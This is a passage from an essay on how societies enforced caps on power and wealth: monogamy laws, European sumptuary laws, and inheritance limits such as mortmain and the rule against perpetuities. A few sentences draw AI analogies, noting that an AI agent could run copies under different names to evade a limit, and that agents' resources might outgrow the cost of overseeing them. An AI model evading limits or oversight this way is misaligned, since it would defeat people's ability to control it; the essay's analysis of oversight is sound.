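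It is puzzling that powerful men ever accepted the limit. *The puzzle of monogamous marriage* (Henrich, Boyd and Richerson, 2012) points out that the men who gain most from polygyny also have the most influence over the law. Yet rules against polygyny are more common in large, unequal states than in small societies. *A peculiar institution?* (Scheidel, 2009) cites a count in which 46% of larger states imposed monogamy, against 10% of chiefdoms and 11% of bands and tribes. Scheidel, a historian, warns that such surveys are rough, and that one of them lists ancient Egypt as monogamous although its kings kept harems.

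Even where polygyny is legal, most men usually have one wife, because they can't support or attract another. A limit of one wife therefore affects only men who could otherwise have more.

### From Athens to modern civil law

Homer's poems describe powerful men with several women, but later Greeks thought of polygamy as a habit of barbarians and tyrants. Athens made monogamy the law in the early sixth century BC. Henrich and colleagues count this among several reforms meant to build solidarity among citizens.

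Athens's monogamy rule restricted little besides marriage. A married Athenian could have a concubine as long as she did not live in his house, and neither law nor custom stopped him from having sex with his slaves. Many of these women came from abroad. Henrich and colleagues note that rich men could therefore have concubines and slaves without leaving fewer citizen women for poor citizens to marry. Athens also seems to have permitted bigamy for a time after the Peloponnesian War had killed many of its men.

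In Rome a bigamist risked prosecution for adultery, but divorce was easy, so a rich man could marry several women one after another. Scholars still disagree about whether a married Roman could also keep a concubine. The emperor Justinian asserted in the sixth century AD that ancient law had forbidden it, but by then Christianity had influenced Roman law for two centuries. Augustus, the first emperor, had tried to get every man between 25 and 60 to marry by restricting what bachelors could inherit. He also made divorce a formal legal act. Most of the emperors who upheld such laws had one wife but had sexual relationships with many other women.

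The Greek and Roman rule mainly limited the number of women who could give a man lawful heirs. A man's child by a slave had no claim on his estate unless he chose to recognise the child. Scheidel therefore describes the system as monogamous marriage combined with polygynous mating.

The medieval church used the same connection between marriage and inheritance to control kings. In the 860s Lothair II, whose kingdom lay between France and Germany, tried to end his childless marriage so that he could marry Waldrada, with whom he already had a son. His own bishops agreed, but Pope Nicholas I overruled them. Lothair died in 869 without a lawful heir, and his uncles divided his kingdom between them. The church gained influence over who could rule, and a king's relatives had reason to insist on its rules because they could gain his lands if he had no lawful heir.

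By the twelfth century, church courts decided most disputes about marriage in western Europe. They could annul a marriage if either partner was already married. From 1215 the church required priests to announce weddings in advance, so that anyone who knew of an obstacle could object. But a couple could still make a valid marriage in private by exchanging promises, and a court might then have to decide which of two women a man had married first. The Catholic Church made such private marriages invalid in 1563 by requiring a priest and witnesses.

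Nobles had other ways round the rule. The church forbade marriage between quite distant relatives, so a man who wanted a new wife could sometimes end his marriage on the grounds that he and his wife were related. Many others kept mistresses. Scheidel describes a long struggle by the church against divorce and concubinage among the elite.

States later took over enforcement. England made bigamy a serious crime in 1604, and civil registers eventually replaced parish ones. Other countries adopted monogamy as European influence spread. Japan began to legislate against polygyny in 1880, Turkey banned it in 1926, India banned it for Hindus in 1955 and Nepal followed in 1963. Many Muslim countries still let a man have up to four wives, the limit set in the Quran. Where monogamy is the law, easier divorce again allows a rich man to marry several women in succession, as it did in Rome.

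### The argument that monogamy reduces conflict

Henrich and colleagues attribute the spread of monogamy to cultural group selection. A society whose rules make it richer, safer or stronger in war tends to expand, and other societies copy it. A rule can spread this way even if the most powerful men in each society would prefer to do without it.

Their main claim is that monogamy reduces competition among men. They imagine 20 women and 20 men, with the men ranked by status. The top 12 men each marry one woman. The top five then take a second wife, the top two a third, and the top man a fourth. All 20 women are now married. Five men have 13 wives between them, and seven have one each. Although no man has more than four wives, the other eight men, or 40%, have none.

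In this account the eight bachelors have little to lose, so they are more willing to steal, fight or gamble for higher status. The married men keep competing too, because each could still take another wife. Under monogamy a rich man gains less from competing and has more reason to invest in his children or a business.

Some of the evidence on crime is good. One group of researchers followed boys from a Massachusetts reform school from age 17 to 70 and compared each man's married years with his unmarried ones. The men were 35% less likely to commit a crime while married, and about half as likely to commit a property or violent crime. This comparison removes the effect of differences in upbringing and lasting character, though some men may marry just when they are settling down anyway.

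Chinese provinces introduced the one-child policy at different times, so the ratio of men to women also changed at different times. A rise of 0.01 in that ratio was associated with a rise of about 3% in property and violent crime. This is evidence about the effects of a surplus of men, but the surplus did not come from polygyny.

Henrich and colleagues compared countries and found that the pool of unmarried men was 13 to 27% larger where polygyny was widespread than where it was almost absent. They warn against placing much confidence in this result because their measure of polygyny was crude and countries differ in many other ways.

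The evidence on savings comes mostly from a model by the economist Michèle Tertilt. In her model of highly polygynous countries, men spend wealth on getting wives and receive payments when their daughters marry. When she imposed monogamy in the model, men had fewer children and put more into savings and production, and income per person rose substantially. The mechanism is plausible, but the result comes from a model rather than from observing a country that changed its law.

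Henrich and colleagues also use records of nineteenth-century Mormons, whose church in the American West allowed men to have several wives. In one sample, 45 rich men and 45 poor men had 183 wives between them. Henrich and colleagues infer that about 93 other men had no wife, which follows only if as many men as women were looking for a spouse.

### Testing the arithmetic

Gaddy and colleagues show that some men can have several wives without leaving other men unmarried if more women than men want to marry. Suppose 40 men and 50 women want to marry. Ten of the men can marry two women each, and the other 30 men can still marry the other 30 women.

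The general rule is simple. Let *r* be the number of marriageable women for each marriageable man, and let polygynous men have *k* wives each on average. If a share *s* of men are polygynous and all the others have one wife, everyone can marry when *sk* + (1 − *s*) = *r*, which gives

*s* = (*r* − 1) / (*k* − 1).

When *r* is 1, *s* is zero, and any polygyny leaves some men single. In the example with 40 men, *r* is 1.25 and *k* is 2, so a quarter of the men can be polygynous without leaving any others single.

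Gaddy and colleagues built a demographic model to work out how large *r* can be. Women usually live longer than men, and if husbands are also older than their wives, more men than women die before reaching marrying age. In a growing population, younger generations are also larger. At 2% growth a year, the group born in a given year starts out about 22% larger than the group born ten years earlier.

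How many men can have several wives without leaving other men single depends heavily on population growth, the age gap between spouses and life expectancy. In a population that is not growing, with no age gap and life expectancies of 45 for men and 50 for women, there are 1.011 women for every man of 25, so only 0.7% of these men can average 2.5 wives if the rest are to have one each. With 2% growth, a ten-year age gap and life expectancies of 30 for men and 38 for women, 52.3% of men of 45 can do this.

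Gaddy and colleagues then checked real populations, using 84.1 million records from 74 censuses in 30 countries between 1969 and 2016. Within each census, they compared districts to see whether those with more polygyny also had more men in their twenties who had never married. They found a clear positive link in 6 censuses, a clear negative link in 34, and no clear link in the other 34. They also tried 116,424 combinations of definitions, age ranges and statistical tests, and in all but 28 the negative links outnumbered the positive ones.

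A local surplus of women explains little of this, since most of the negative link remained after they adjusted for the ratio of men to women. They suggest, but have not directly tested, that where polygyny is common, everyone is also under strong pressure to marry. The Mormon records fit this pattern. In the 1880 US census, the 24 counties with Mormon polygyny had a smaller share of unmarried young men than the rest of the West, the Midwest or the Northeast, though a larger share than the South. Even if those 90 households left 93 men without wives, they did not make bachelors unusually common in the area.

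This refutes the claim that polygyny must leave a large share of men without wives, which is the usual first step in the argument about crime. Polygyny could still keep some men from marrying, since a district where everyone feels pressure to marry might have even fewer bachelors if it banned polygyny. The finding also doesn't contradict the evidence that married men commit fewer crimes, or Tertilt's argument about savings, which doesn't require a large pool of bachelors. *Integrating economic and evolutionary approaches to polygynous marriage*, a review of the wider literature, reports that some studies link polygyny to more social conflict and others are inconclusive.

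These results are also harder to apply to the period when monogamy first became law. Ancient and medieval populations grew slowly, if at all, which left less demographic room for polygyny than there is in modern Africa. And we can learn little from modern censuses about a society whose ruler has a hundred wives.

### Diminishing returns to extra wives

Perhaps monogamy needed little enforcement because most men had little to gain by breaking it. Societies with settled, land-scarce farming have more unequal wealth but less polygyny than societies that grow crops where land is plentiful. In *Greater wealth inequality, less polygyny* (2018), Ross, Borgerhoff Mulder and colleagues looked for an explanation in 11,813 individual records of wealth, marriage and children from 29 populations.

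Researchers found that settled farming populations had few rich men. On average, 11% of men in these populations owned half the wealth, compared with about 26% in populations that grew crops on plentiful land. Extreme inequality can reduce polygyny because it leaves most men too poor to support a second wife.

The few rich men also gained less from each extra wife, partly because the wives had to share their husband's land. But Ross and colleagues measured a further loss that remains even if each wife has as much wealth as an only wife would. In their model, *n* such wives bring *n*^δ times as many surviving children as one, so if δ is 0.5, four wives bring only twice as many. Their estimate of δ was reliably below 1 in all but four of the populations for which they could estimate it. A man with ten times the wealth of his neighbours would therefore not marry ten times as many women.

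They can't yet say why the returns fall so fast. A father has limited time for his children, and co-wives may quarrel instead of helping each other. Infections that cause infertility are another possibility. If each woman has a 7% chance of carrying one, a man with ten wives has a 52% chance of marrying at least one carrier, and he could then pass the infection to his other wives. Unmarried men might also make trouble for a man with many wives, and they would be more dangerous once they had the lethal weapons that Grueter and colleagues discuss.

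The evidence for this explanation is weakest for settled farmers, the group that matters most to it. Only four of the 29 populations were settled farmers, and three of those were English, German and Polish, whose people had lived under monogamy rules for centuries. The law may partly explain their low rates of polygyny. The study also counted remarriage as polygyny, so it measured more than the number of wives a man had at once. Ross and colleagues checked the wealth figures against 14 more historical societies and found the same shortage of rich men, but some of the reconstructed figures for those societies are disputed.

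Diminishing returns also cannot explain why the richest men obeyed the rule. Rulers in Egypt, China and the Inca empire kept large harems, so they evidently thought extra women were worth having. The theory can explain why monogamy was relatively easy to introduce. Most men already had one wife and lost nothing under the rule, so the law had to restrain only a small elite. Ross and colleagues see their account as compatible with that of Henrich and colleagues, since monogamy could first become common for economic reasons and then spread because it helped whole societies.

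Someone still had to punish men who took more than one wife, which was risky when the man was powerful. *Disease dynamics and costly punishment can foster socially imposed monogamy* (Bauch and McElreath, 2016) offers one possible reason to take that risk. In its simulation, sexually transmitted infections persist once groups become large enough, and they spread especially well among polygynists and their wives. Monogamous people who punish polygynists are then less exposed to infection and have more children. Ordinary people would therefore benefit from enforcing monogamy, but this result comes from a simulation rather than from records of people doing so.

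It's also uncertain how much the cap evened out the number of children men had. *Reproductive inequality in humans and other mammals* (Ross, Hooper and colleagues, 2023) compared 90 human societies with 49 other mammal species. The number of offspring varied less among men than among males of most other mammals. But men were not significantly more equal in societies that required monogamy than in those that allowed polygyny.

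One reason is that polygyny is usually limited even where it's legal. Another may be that human children need a lot of care and resources from both parents, which reduces what a man gains from having more wives. A finer comparison of 19 populations did find more inequality among men where more women shared a husband, though it again counted remarriage. The societies in the sample were mostly foragers, herders and rural communities, so imposing monogamy on an emperor with a harem could have had a much larger effect.

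### Why the rule is easy to check

Marriage is hard to hide without losing much of its value. Relatives, creditors and courts need to know who is married to whom, because inheritance and debts depend on it. A man who keeps a second marriage secret can't easily use it to give his second wife's children a claim on his estate.

When the federal government began to prosecute American Mormons for polygamy, they hid their plural marriages, and prosecutors often couldn't prove that a wedding had taken place. In 1882 Congress therefore made it a crime for a man to live with more than one woman as his wives, something neighbours could observe. Courts convicted more than a thousand men. In 1887 Congress required written records of all marriages in the territories and moved to seize much of the church's property. The church officially gave up polygamy in 1890.

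Spouses also have their own reasons to enforce the rule. A second wife takes some of the husband's time and money from the first, and her children may take part of the inheritance. Henrich and colleagues cite a review of 69 polygynous societies that found none in which co-wives had harmonious relations. Islamic law lets a bride protect her interest by including a term in her marriage contract that ends the marriage if her husband marries again. A court can wait for a complaint instead of searching for offenders. This works less well if the first wife depends on her husband for food and shelter and has nowhere else to go.

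Many people also come to think that the rule is right and follow it without supervision, much as developers try to train restraint into AI models. The rule is also much harder to evade than a limit on land, because a man cannot easily hold a marriage through someone else. Licinius Stolo could put land in his son's name and hope to go on controlling it. If he had wanted a second wife and arranged for his son to marry her, she would have been the son's wife, and her children would have been the son's heirs.

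A man can instead pose as two people, with a different name and wife in each of two towns. Bigamists have done this, especially before central registers existed. But both wives know his face, and he can't be in both homes on the same night. Each further marriage takes more of his time and adds another person who might expose him. An AI agent can run a copy under each name at the same time, and the copies have no shared face to connect them.

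## Sumptuary laws and why they were abandoned

Sumptuary laws limited spending on dress and other display. European governments passed more than a thousand of them and had dropped nearly all of them by the early nineteenth century. These laws should have been among the easiest caps to enforce, because people wear fine clothes to be seen, which makes clothes even easier to check than marriages.

The Roman Republic had sumptuary laws. *The Political Economy of Status Competition* (Desierto and Koyama, 2024) dates the earliest medieval one to Genoa in 1157. The laws became much more common after the Black Death of 1347 to 1352, and governments kept passing many of them until the seventeenth century. Most covered clothing, but some limited the size of weddings and baptisms.

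Before factories made cloth cheap, clothing was often a household's largest expense after bare necessities. A fifteenth-century preacher claimed that some women in Florence paid more than 60 florins for a pair of shoes, when a skilled worker earned about 37 florins a year. Very few women can have spent that much, but a fashionable pair could cost several florins.

### The English statute of 1363

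England's statute of 1363, which the Ames Foundation reproduces, sorted people into many narrow groups. For most groups, it capped the price they could pay for a whole cloth, meaning a full standard length from the loom.

| Group | Dearest cloth, in shillings | Other rules |
|---|---|---|
| Ploughmen, shepherds and others with goods worth under 40 shillings | Only blanket cloth and cheap russet wool | Linen belts |
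| Servants | About 27 | No silk, gold, silver or embroidery |
| Craftsmen and yeomen | 40 | No silk, gold, silver or jewels |
| Gentlemen below the rank of knight, with under £100 a year from land | 60 | No silk, gold, silver, jewels or fur |
| Esquires with at least £133 a year from land | About 67 | Silk and some silver allowed |
| Less wealthy knights | 80 | No cloth of gold or ermine |
| Knights with about £267 to £1,000 a year from land | No limit | No ermine; jewels only on the head |

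The statute set no limits for lords. It made some allowance for new wealth. A merchant with goods worth £500 could dress like a gentleman with £100 a year from land, and a merchant with goods worth £1,000 could dress like a gentleman with £200 a year. But no amount of wealth from trade entitled a merchant to dress like a knight.

Wives and children had to dress according to the husband's or father's rank, so for this purpose a family counted as one holder. Anyone who broke the rules forfeited the clothes to the king. Clothmakers and drapers had to supply enough cloth at each permitted price, so that nobody could use a shortage of legal cloth as an excuse.

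The rules took effect in February 1364 and lasted about a year. The parliament roll in British History Online's *Edward III* (2005) records that in early 1365 the Commons asked the king to let people of every rank choose their own food and clothing, and he agreed. The Commons included 112 town representatives, and the statute had applied to many of their neighbours.

A statute from 1463 lasted longer. In it, Parliament complained that people had ignored the earlier laws because nobody punished offenders, and this time it set fines according to rank. A knight below the rank of lord owed £20 for wearing cloth of gold. A man with less than 40 shillings a year from property owed 40 shillings for wearing fustian, a much humbler cloth. Tailors who made jackets too short and shoemakers who made shoes with points longer than two inches also had to pay fines.

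### Whom the laws restrained

Most sumptuary laws restrained people below the elite. In 1363, a rich craftsman could not wear silk, while a lord could wear as much as he liked. Rome's land limit was meant for the largest landholders, but sumptuary laws mainly protected rank by stopping other people from looking like the elite.

Governments gave other reasons, such as preventing sin, reducing crime and leaving people with more money for taxes. Some of these reasons were probably sincere, but the details of the laws usually favoured whoever held power. Edward IV's law of 1483 reserved purple silk for his close family, excluding everyone else regardless of rank.

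Elites sometimes restrained one another. If one Roman senator spent lavishly, the others had to match him or lose standing, and all of them could end up poorer with no one gaining. Historians see many Roman sumptuary laws as an attempt to stop this, according to the *Online Appendices* to Desierto and Koyama's article. The shoguns who ruled Japan from 1600 limited great lords to ten horses and twenty standard-bearers at a wedding, and many of their other laws applied to samurai. Some Jewish communities limited their members' finery because one family's jewels might tempt the local ruler to tax everyone, which gave each member a reason to enforce the rule.

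French kings had stopped exempting nobles and clergy from sumptuary laws by the late sixteenth century, according to USTC's *The Fabric of Everyday Life*. An ordinance of 1583 gave part of the fines to the poor.

English kings also tried to limit the number of men a lord could dress in his own badge or colours, because these followers helped him intimidate courts and neighbours. A statute of 1399 banned lords from giving such liveries to knights, esquires or yeomen, though the king could still give his own to some of them. The statute limited powerful men, but it was hard to enforce. The Ames Foundation's notes describe a similar ordinance of 1390 as one of many futile efforts.

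### Tailors, informers and unwilling officials

An officer could easily see a silk sleeve, but to identify a violation he also had to know the wearer's rank and perhaps his income. Authorities therefore often targeted clothes makers and sellers. Florence fined a tailor more than the customer who owned the forbidden garment. Milan jailed tailors who sold forbidden goods, and Venice both fined and jailed shoemakers whose platform soles exceeded the legal height. A city had far fewer tailors than customers, so watching the tailors made it easier to catch violations with less effort.

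Other rules encouraged people to report one another. In France, informers received part of the fine and notaries had to report violations. Judges who failed to enforce the law risked punishment. Some laws required families to announce a wedding days ahead and hand in a guest list. Male heads of household often had to answer for violations by their wives and daughters, and Florence could take the fine out of a woman's dowry.

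Splitting possessions among relatives was little use against these laws, because a silk coat gave standing only to the person who wore it. People changed the product instead. Florentines bought an expensive fur called *lattizi*, a name so vague that historians are unsure which animal the fur came from. Women may have invented the name to get round the law.

Guilds helped with enforcement, perhaps because some of the laws favoured their products over imported luxuries. In 1410 the authorities in Faenza, a town in northern Italy, ordered guilds to read the law aloud to their members at least every six months. From 1433 Florence reserved at least five places on its enforcement committee for members of the major guilds.

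People willing to enforce sumptuary laws were hard to find. In 1427 Florence could not find citizens to serve on its special board and had to reassign other officials. Elizabethan London appointed men of substance in each ward to police clothing and soon needed more of them. Stopping well-dressed neighbours in the street must have been unpleasant, and it brought little reward.

Venice kept a sumptuary board for more than two centuries. In 1514 the Great Council, the assembly of Venetian noblemen, elected three officials to a new *magistrato alle pompe*, or magistracy on luxury. The Senate added two more in 1559. Other magistrates interfered with the board's sentences so often that in 1652 the republic set up a panel of seven nobles to review them. The board passed its last laws in 1749 and afterwards worked on other things, such as decorating the city and fighting fires.

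The money from fines may have helped keep enforcement going in Venice. One fine of 25 ducats was worth eight times the monthly fee of the notary who handled the cases. But an enforcer who depends on fines for income has less reason to want complete obedience, and in fifteenth-century Savoy people came to see the fines as a useful tax on luxury.

### Were the laws dead letters?

The essayist Michel de Montaigne thought that French sumptuary laws did the opposite of what kings intended. He argued that forbidding velvet to everyone except princes only made people want it more, and that kings would do better to stop wearing it themselves. Many historians have agreed that the laws did not work, and they can point to how often rulers repeated them. Louis XIV alone issued 52. But a ruler might pass a new law because people had ignored the old one or because fashions had changed, so the number of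 laws is weak evidence of whether they worked.

Records of punishment are better evidence, and one from Wildberg, a small town in the German duchy of Württemberg, is unusually complete. Officials there fined 110 people for wearing forbidden garments between February 1713 and February 1714. Desierto and Koyama note that the town had about 1,300 inhabitants, so roughly one person in twelve was fined.

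The list covers 218 garments, most of them small items of silk or calico (a cotton cloth). About nine in ten of the people fined were women. They paid 6 Kreuzer on average, which took a maidservant more than six days to earn. The four grown men on the list paid an average of 13.5 Kreuzer, a little under two days' earnings for a weaver.

Wildberg's authorities also used shame and the threat of poverty. In 1682 the pastor told a barber-surgeon, in front of several women, to take a ribbon off his collar, and the resulting feud lasted nine years. In 1687 the church court refused poor relief to a widow because her children had dressed above their station.

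Many people in Württemberg stood to gain from these rules. Employers feared that servants who wanted fine clothes would ask for higher wages, guild masters wanted customers to buy local cloth, and some husbands wanted help limiting their wives' spending. In a town this small, they also knew who was entitled to wear what.

These fines are hard to reconcile with the view that nobody enforced the laws. They also show that many people bought the clothes anyway, and a prosperous family could treat the fine as part of the price. The year may not have been typical, because Württemberg had issued a new ordinance in December 1712, two months before the record begins.

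Inventories and wills give some idea of whether the laws changed what people owned. In one Württemberg village, most people seem to have complied until the last quarter of the eighteenth century. Bright colours and exotic fabrics became common in women's dress only after about 1800, when the rules had gone. The sample is only 444 inventories, though, and other things changed in those years too. In England, a historian who read 160 wills by late medieval artisans found one possible violation, a silk girdle. On this evidence, obedience varied widely by place and period, but the laws did constrain some people.

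### Why laws might increase and then decline with income

Desierto and Koyama offer an explanation for both the spread of the laws and their disappearance. Their model has two groups, an elite and everyone else, who spend their income on ordinary goods and on finery. Other people simply enjoy finery, but the elite cares about how far its own display exceeds theirs. Its satisfaction is

*u*(*x*ᴇ, *l*ᴇ − *l*ʙ),

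where *x*ᴇ is the elite's consumption of ordinary goods, *l*ᴇ is its finery and *l*ʙ is everyone else's. The elite can widen the gap by buying more for itself or by passing a law that limits *l*ʙ.

The law costs money to enforce. If total income is *Y* and the elite takes a share τ of it, its budget under a law that people disobey is

τ*Y* = *x*ᴇ + ρ*l*ᴇ + *C*ꜰ + *C*.

Here ρ is the price of finery, *C*ꜰ is the fixed cost of enforcement, and *C* is the extra cost of dealing with people who disobey. *C* rises with the amount of finery they wear, because officers have more to inspect. People who disobey face a possible fine, much as in the deterrence condition.

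Income changes the elite's choice. Suppose a law limits other people to 10 units of finery. To enforce it, the elite gives up 5 units of its own finery if people obey and 25 if rich people disobey.

| Income | Others' finery: no law / law | Elite's finery: no law / law | Gap: no law / law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 / 5 | 50 / 45 | 45 / 40 |
| Middle | 30 / 10 | 100 / 95 | 70 / 85 |
| High | 80 / 70 | 200 / 175 | 120 / 105 |

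When incomes are low, people outside the elite can't afford enough finery to exceed the legal limit, so a law would only waste the elite's money. At middle incomes, they could buy 30 units of finery but obey the law because they can't afford to risk the fine. The elite gives up 5 units of finery and gains 15 units of distance from them. When incomes are high, people outside the elite want much more finery than the law allows, and they can pay a fine and still dress well. The elite would spend 25 units on policing to reduce other people's finery by only 10.

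The elite in the last row is richer than before and could easily pay to enforce the law. It abandons the law because spending the money on its own clothes sets it further apart than spending it on enforcement would.

Desierto and Koyama also expect the pattern to be stronger where the elite takes a smaller share of income, since that elite can't easily outspend its rivals. Their model predicts an eventual decline only under certain assumptions about how quickly the gains from a law and the temptation to disobey it change with income. If fines cover enough of the cost of enforcement, the decline may come late or not at all.

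### Testing the explanation

Desierto and Koyama collected 1,181 sumptuary laws from across Europe between 1100 and 1850 and compared them with estimates of income per person. Countries with middling incomes passed the most laws, as the model predicts. But their main statistical test had only 50 observations, partly because many medieval income estimates are missing. When they allowed for lasting differences between countries, the pattern had the same shape, but the estimates were too imprecise to distinguish it from chance. Their count also treats renewals as new laws and doesn't show how strictly the laws were enforced.

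A more careful test of the increase in laws used data from Italian cities. Plague kept returning after the Black Death, at times that seem to have been largely random. Each outbreak killed workers, and the survivors could demand higher wages. If the model is right, the elite should then have felt more threatened and passed more laws.

The data cover more than 300 sumptuary laws in over 40 cities between 1100 and 1500. Each additional plague outbreak in the previous two decades was associated with about a fifth more laws. Before 1348, cities that would later suffer many outbreaks passed laws at about the same rate as those that would suffer few, which makes it less likely that the two groups simply differed from the start.

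Desierto and Koyama use plague as a proxy for rising incomes because there are no income figures for most of these cities, but plague may have affected the laws in other ways. One historian suggests that survivors spent more freely because they were relieved to be alive. The estimated effect also falls by about half when Desierto and Koyama leave out the cities that lost more than half their people in the Black Death. The list of laws stops in 1500, so this test can't address the laws' decline.

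Plague had a clear effect on legislation in republics and little or none in cities under a single ruler. Desierto and Koyama take this as support for their prediction about the elite's share of income. The pattern would also make sense if the leading families of a republic wanted to stop one another from standing out, as Roman senators did, since a despot had no equals to worry about.

### The end of the laws

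The best evidence on the decline comes from France, where the number of laws per decade rose and then fell as incomes grew. Seventeenth-century laws required more and more searches of workshops and shops, and merchants had to keep inventories to prove that they sold nothing illegal. Even so, officials struggled to tell who was entitled to wear what, and when the crown banned one luxury, people bought another.

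Cheaper clothing then made enforcement a much larger task. By the eighteenth century even poorer French people could buy cheap silks, and an English servant could buy a ready-made gown for eight shillings, perhaps a week's wages or less. The guilds that had helped search workshops were also losing power, especially in western Europe. Sumptuary laws seem to have peaked at a lower level of income in countries with weak guilds, as one would expect if enforcement was harder there.

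Cost doesn't explain why every government abandoned its sumptuary laws. Ottoman sultans issued more clothing laws in the eighteenth century, just as western European rulers were giving theirs up, and abolished the traditional ones in 1829 as part of wider reforms. Japan kept its laws until a new government scrapped them all at once after 1868. In western Europe, governments had also become more interested in protecting their textile industries from foreign competition than in stopping merchants from wearing silk.

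Where the explanation does hold, the cap failed because the people it bound grew richer relative to the cost of policing them. A fixed fine deters a family less as its income rises, and officers have more to inspect when more families can afford silk. Enforcement could have kept up only by becoming cheaper at a similar pace. The same problem could arise with AI agents if their resources grow faster than the cost of overseeing them falls. The French cap could fail without anyone defeating the officials or repealing their powers, because the officials had to search more shops every year to protect a distinction that the rich could preserve more cheaply by buying better clothes.

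## Limits on what can be inherited

Officials who policed dress had to keep watching, because people dress every day. A limit on inheritance applies only when somebody dies, and it is easier to enforce then because the holder can no longer hide property, hire lawyers or intimidate anyone. The heirs usually need an official record of the transfer, since a bank or a buyer will want proof that they own the shares or the house. Heirs also tend to have conflicting interests, and a daughter whose brother has taken too much has good reason to go to court.

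Estate tax records can be very complete. France taxed all estates until 1956, so anyone with a savings account appears in the data, as the economic historian Jean-Laurent Rosenthal explains in Caltech's *Two Hundred Years of Wealth and Inequality in Paris*.

The drawback is that people know they will die and can prepare for it. A rich person may have forty years to do so, and most evasion of inheritance limits therefore happens during the holder's lifetime. A penalty imposed after the holder's death can also hurt only the people left behind.

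### Land in a dead hand

In medieval England most landholders held their land from a lord, who profited when they died. An adult heir paid the lord a fee to take over. If the heir was a child, the lord often ran the estate until the heir came of age, and if there was no heir, the lord got the land back. A monastery never died, so a lord whose tenant gave land to one lost these benefits for good. Lawyers called such ownership mortmain, or "dead hand".

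Edward I's statute of 1279 (reproduced in the Internet History Sourcebooks Project's *Statute of Mortmain, 1279*) banned any sale, gift or lease that would bring land into mortmain. The king complained that religious houses were depriving the realm of services meant for its defence, and depriving lords of land that should have returned to them. *The Statute of 1279 and Its Antecedents* (2012) describes the law as the climax of decades of anxiety among landlords, though historians still disagree about exactly why the king passed it.

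The penalty was forfeiture, and whoever enforced the rule kept the land. The immediate lord had a year to seize it. If he did nothing, the next lord up had six months, and the right passed to each higher lord in turn until it reached the king. This gave English lords a stronger reason to enforce the rule, and to do so quickly, than Roman magistrates, who had gained little by prosecuting people who held too much land.

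Religious houses looked for ways round the ban. They had taken thousand-year leases under earlier, narrower rules, which is why the 1279 statute mentions leases. After the statute, some sued for land they wanted while the owner deliberately failed to defend the case. Others had friends hold land on their behalf, until Parliament banned that too in 1391. They could still buy a licence from the king, who could allow a gift for a fee after royal officials had asked who would lose by it. This made the ban closer to a tax, and the church still owned a great deal of land when Henry VIII seized the monasteries' estates in the 1530s.

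### How long the dead can control property

Landed families also wanted their estates to last, so they used the entail, which passed land from heir to heir and was meant to stop any of them from selling it. From the late fifteenth century, an heir could break an entail through a staged lawsuit called a common recovery. Lawyers then looked for arrangements that a recovery couldn't break, and judges had to decide how long these could last.

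Ames Foundation's *English Legal History* describes the leading case, a dispute within the Howard family. The earl of Arundel's eldest son, Thomas, was mentally incompetent and unlikely to have children. The earl expected his second son, Henry, to inherit the title eventually, so he left Henry some land on the condition that it would pass to a younger son, Charles, if Henry became earl. Thomas died childless in 1677. By then Henry had used a legal procedure called a common recovery to try to make the land his own, and Charles sued him.

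Lord Nottingham, the Lord Chancellor, decided for Charles in 1682. He thought that attempts to tie up land for ever "fight against God", because nobody can foresee how a family's affairs will turn out. But this condition would be settled within the lifetime of people the earl knew, and Nottingham saw no harm in that. Asked where he would draw the line, he said he would stop wherever "any visible Inconvenience doth appear". His successor reversed the decision, but the House of Lords restored it in 1685. The case gave English law its limit on how long the dead can control property, although the ruling itself upheld the earl's condition.

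Nineteenth-century lawyers turned this into a precise rule, now called the rule against perpetuities. A gift that depends on future events is valid only if it must either take effect or fail within 21 years of the death of someone who was alive when the gift was made. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach (2005), in *Jurisdictional Competition for Trust Funds*, explain that the rule is meant to let people provide for those they could have known, and for the next generation until it grows up.

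The rule can be strict even about gifts that look harmless. Suppose a man dies in 2000 and leaves money in trust. The income goes to his son for life, then to the son's widow for life, and after her death the money goes to whichever of the son's descendants are still alive. The son is 40, with a wife and a ten-year-old daughter. His wife might die, and in 2025 he might marry a woman of 24, who was born after his father's death. Suppose he dies in 2035, and his daughter, the last member of the family who was alive in 2000, dies in 2060. The deadline is then 2081. If the widow lives until 2090, nobody will know which descendants get the money until nine years after the deadline.

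Under the traditional rule, this possibility, however unlikely, makes the gift to the descendants void from the start. The son and any widow still receive their income. Relatives who would receive the money if the gift failed have a strong reason to sue, so the courts don't need inspectors.

English landowners kept their estates together while complying with the rule. A father held the land only for his lifetime, and his eldest son would inherit it under an entail. When the son turned 21 and wanted money for a season in London, the father agreed to provide it if the son helped him break the entail and make a new one. Under the new one, the son would also hold the land only for life, and the entail would pass to his unborn son. Families could repeat this every generation. According to the Ames Foundation's outline, the practice remained popular until heavy taxes made it unattractive after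 the Second World War.

Lawyers also learned to lengthen the period. The *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009 Explanatory Notes* (2009) describe a "royal lives clause", which ties a trust to the lives of, say, all of Queen Victoria's descendants living when the trust begins. At least one of them will probably live a long time, so the trust can last about a century. The rule limited how long one person could decide what happened to a family's property, but not how much the family could own.

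### Compulsory division in France

French revolutionaries went further and took away most of a parent's freedom to choose an heir. The civil code of 1804 softened their rules a little. A parent with one child could leave half of the estate to anyone, a parent with two could leave a third, and a parent with three or more could leave a quarter. The children shared the rest equally. A father of three with 120,000 francs could leave an extra 30,000 to his favourite and 30,000 to each child from the remaining 90,000, so the favourite received 60,000 and the other two received 30,000 each.

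The children enforced this themselves, as an heir could ask a court to divide the estate. The division generally counted gifts a parent had already made to a child. *L’influence des lois successorales sur le progrès social* (2022) treats counting these gifts as the code's most characteristic way of putting equality into practice.

Some families pressed the other heirs to give up their claims, according to Rosental in *Pratiques successorales et fécondité*. Others kept dividing land unequally, using the freedom the code left them, as Environmental History Now's *From Firstborns to Equal Shares* (2024) notes. Parents could also avoid dividing the farm by having fewer children. *Revolutionary Transition* compares people on either side of old boundaries between inheritance customs, before and after the reforms. It finds that the Revolution's rules reduced fertility by 0.5 children per woman,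 largely because parents wanted to keep their land in one piece. Rosental had earlier found only a small and complicated effect, but his data were patchier, and the newer estimate rests on a stronger comparison.

Compulsory division did not stop large fortunes from growing. In *Wealth Concentration in a Developing Economy*, Piketty, Postel-Vinay and Rosenthal used estate tax records to measure wealth in Paris and in France as a whole from 1807 to 1994. They found that wealth became more concentrated until 1914, most rapidly after 1860. Aristocratic fortunes declined, but industrial and financial ones grew enormously.

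A family can stay rich even if it divides its fortune in every generation. If each generation lasts thirty years and the fortune is split three ways every time, it has to grow by only about 3.7% a year for each heir to end up as rich as the parent. Heirs also marry other heirs. If two children each inherit half a fortune and marry someone equally rich, each couple is as rich as the parents were.

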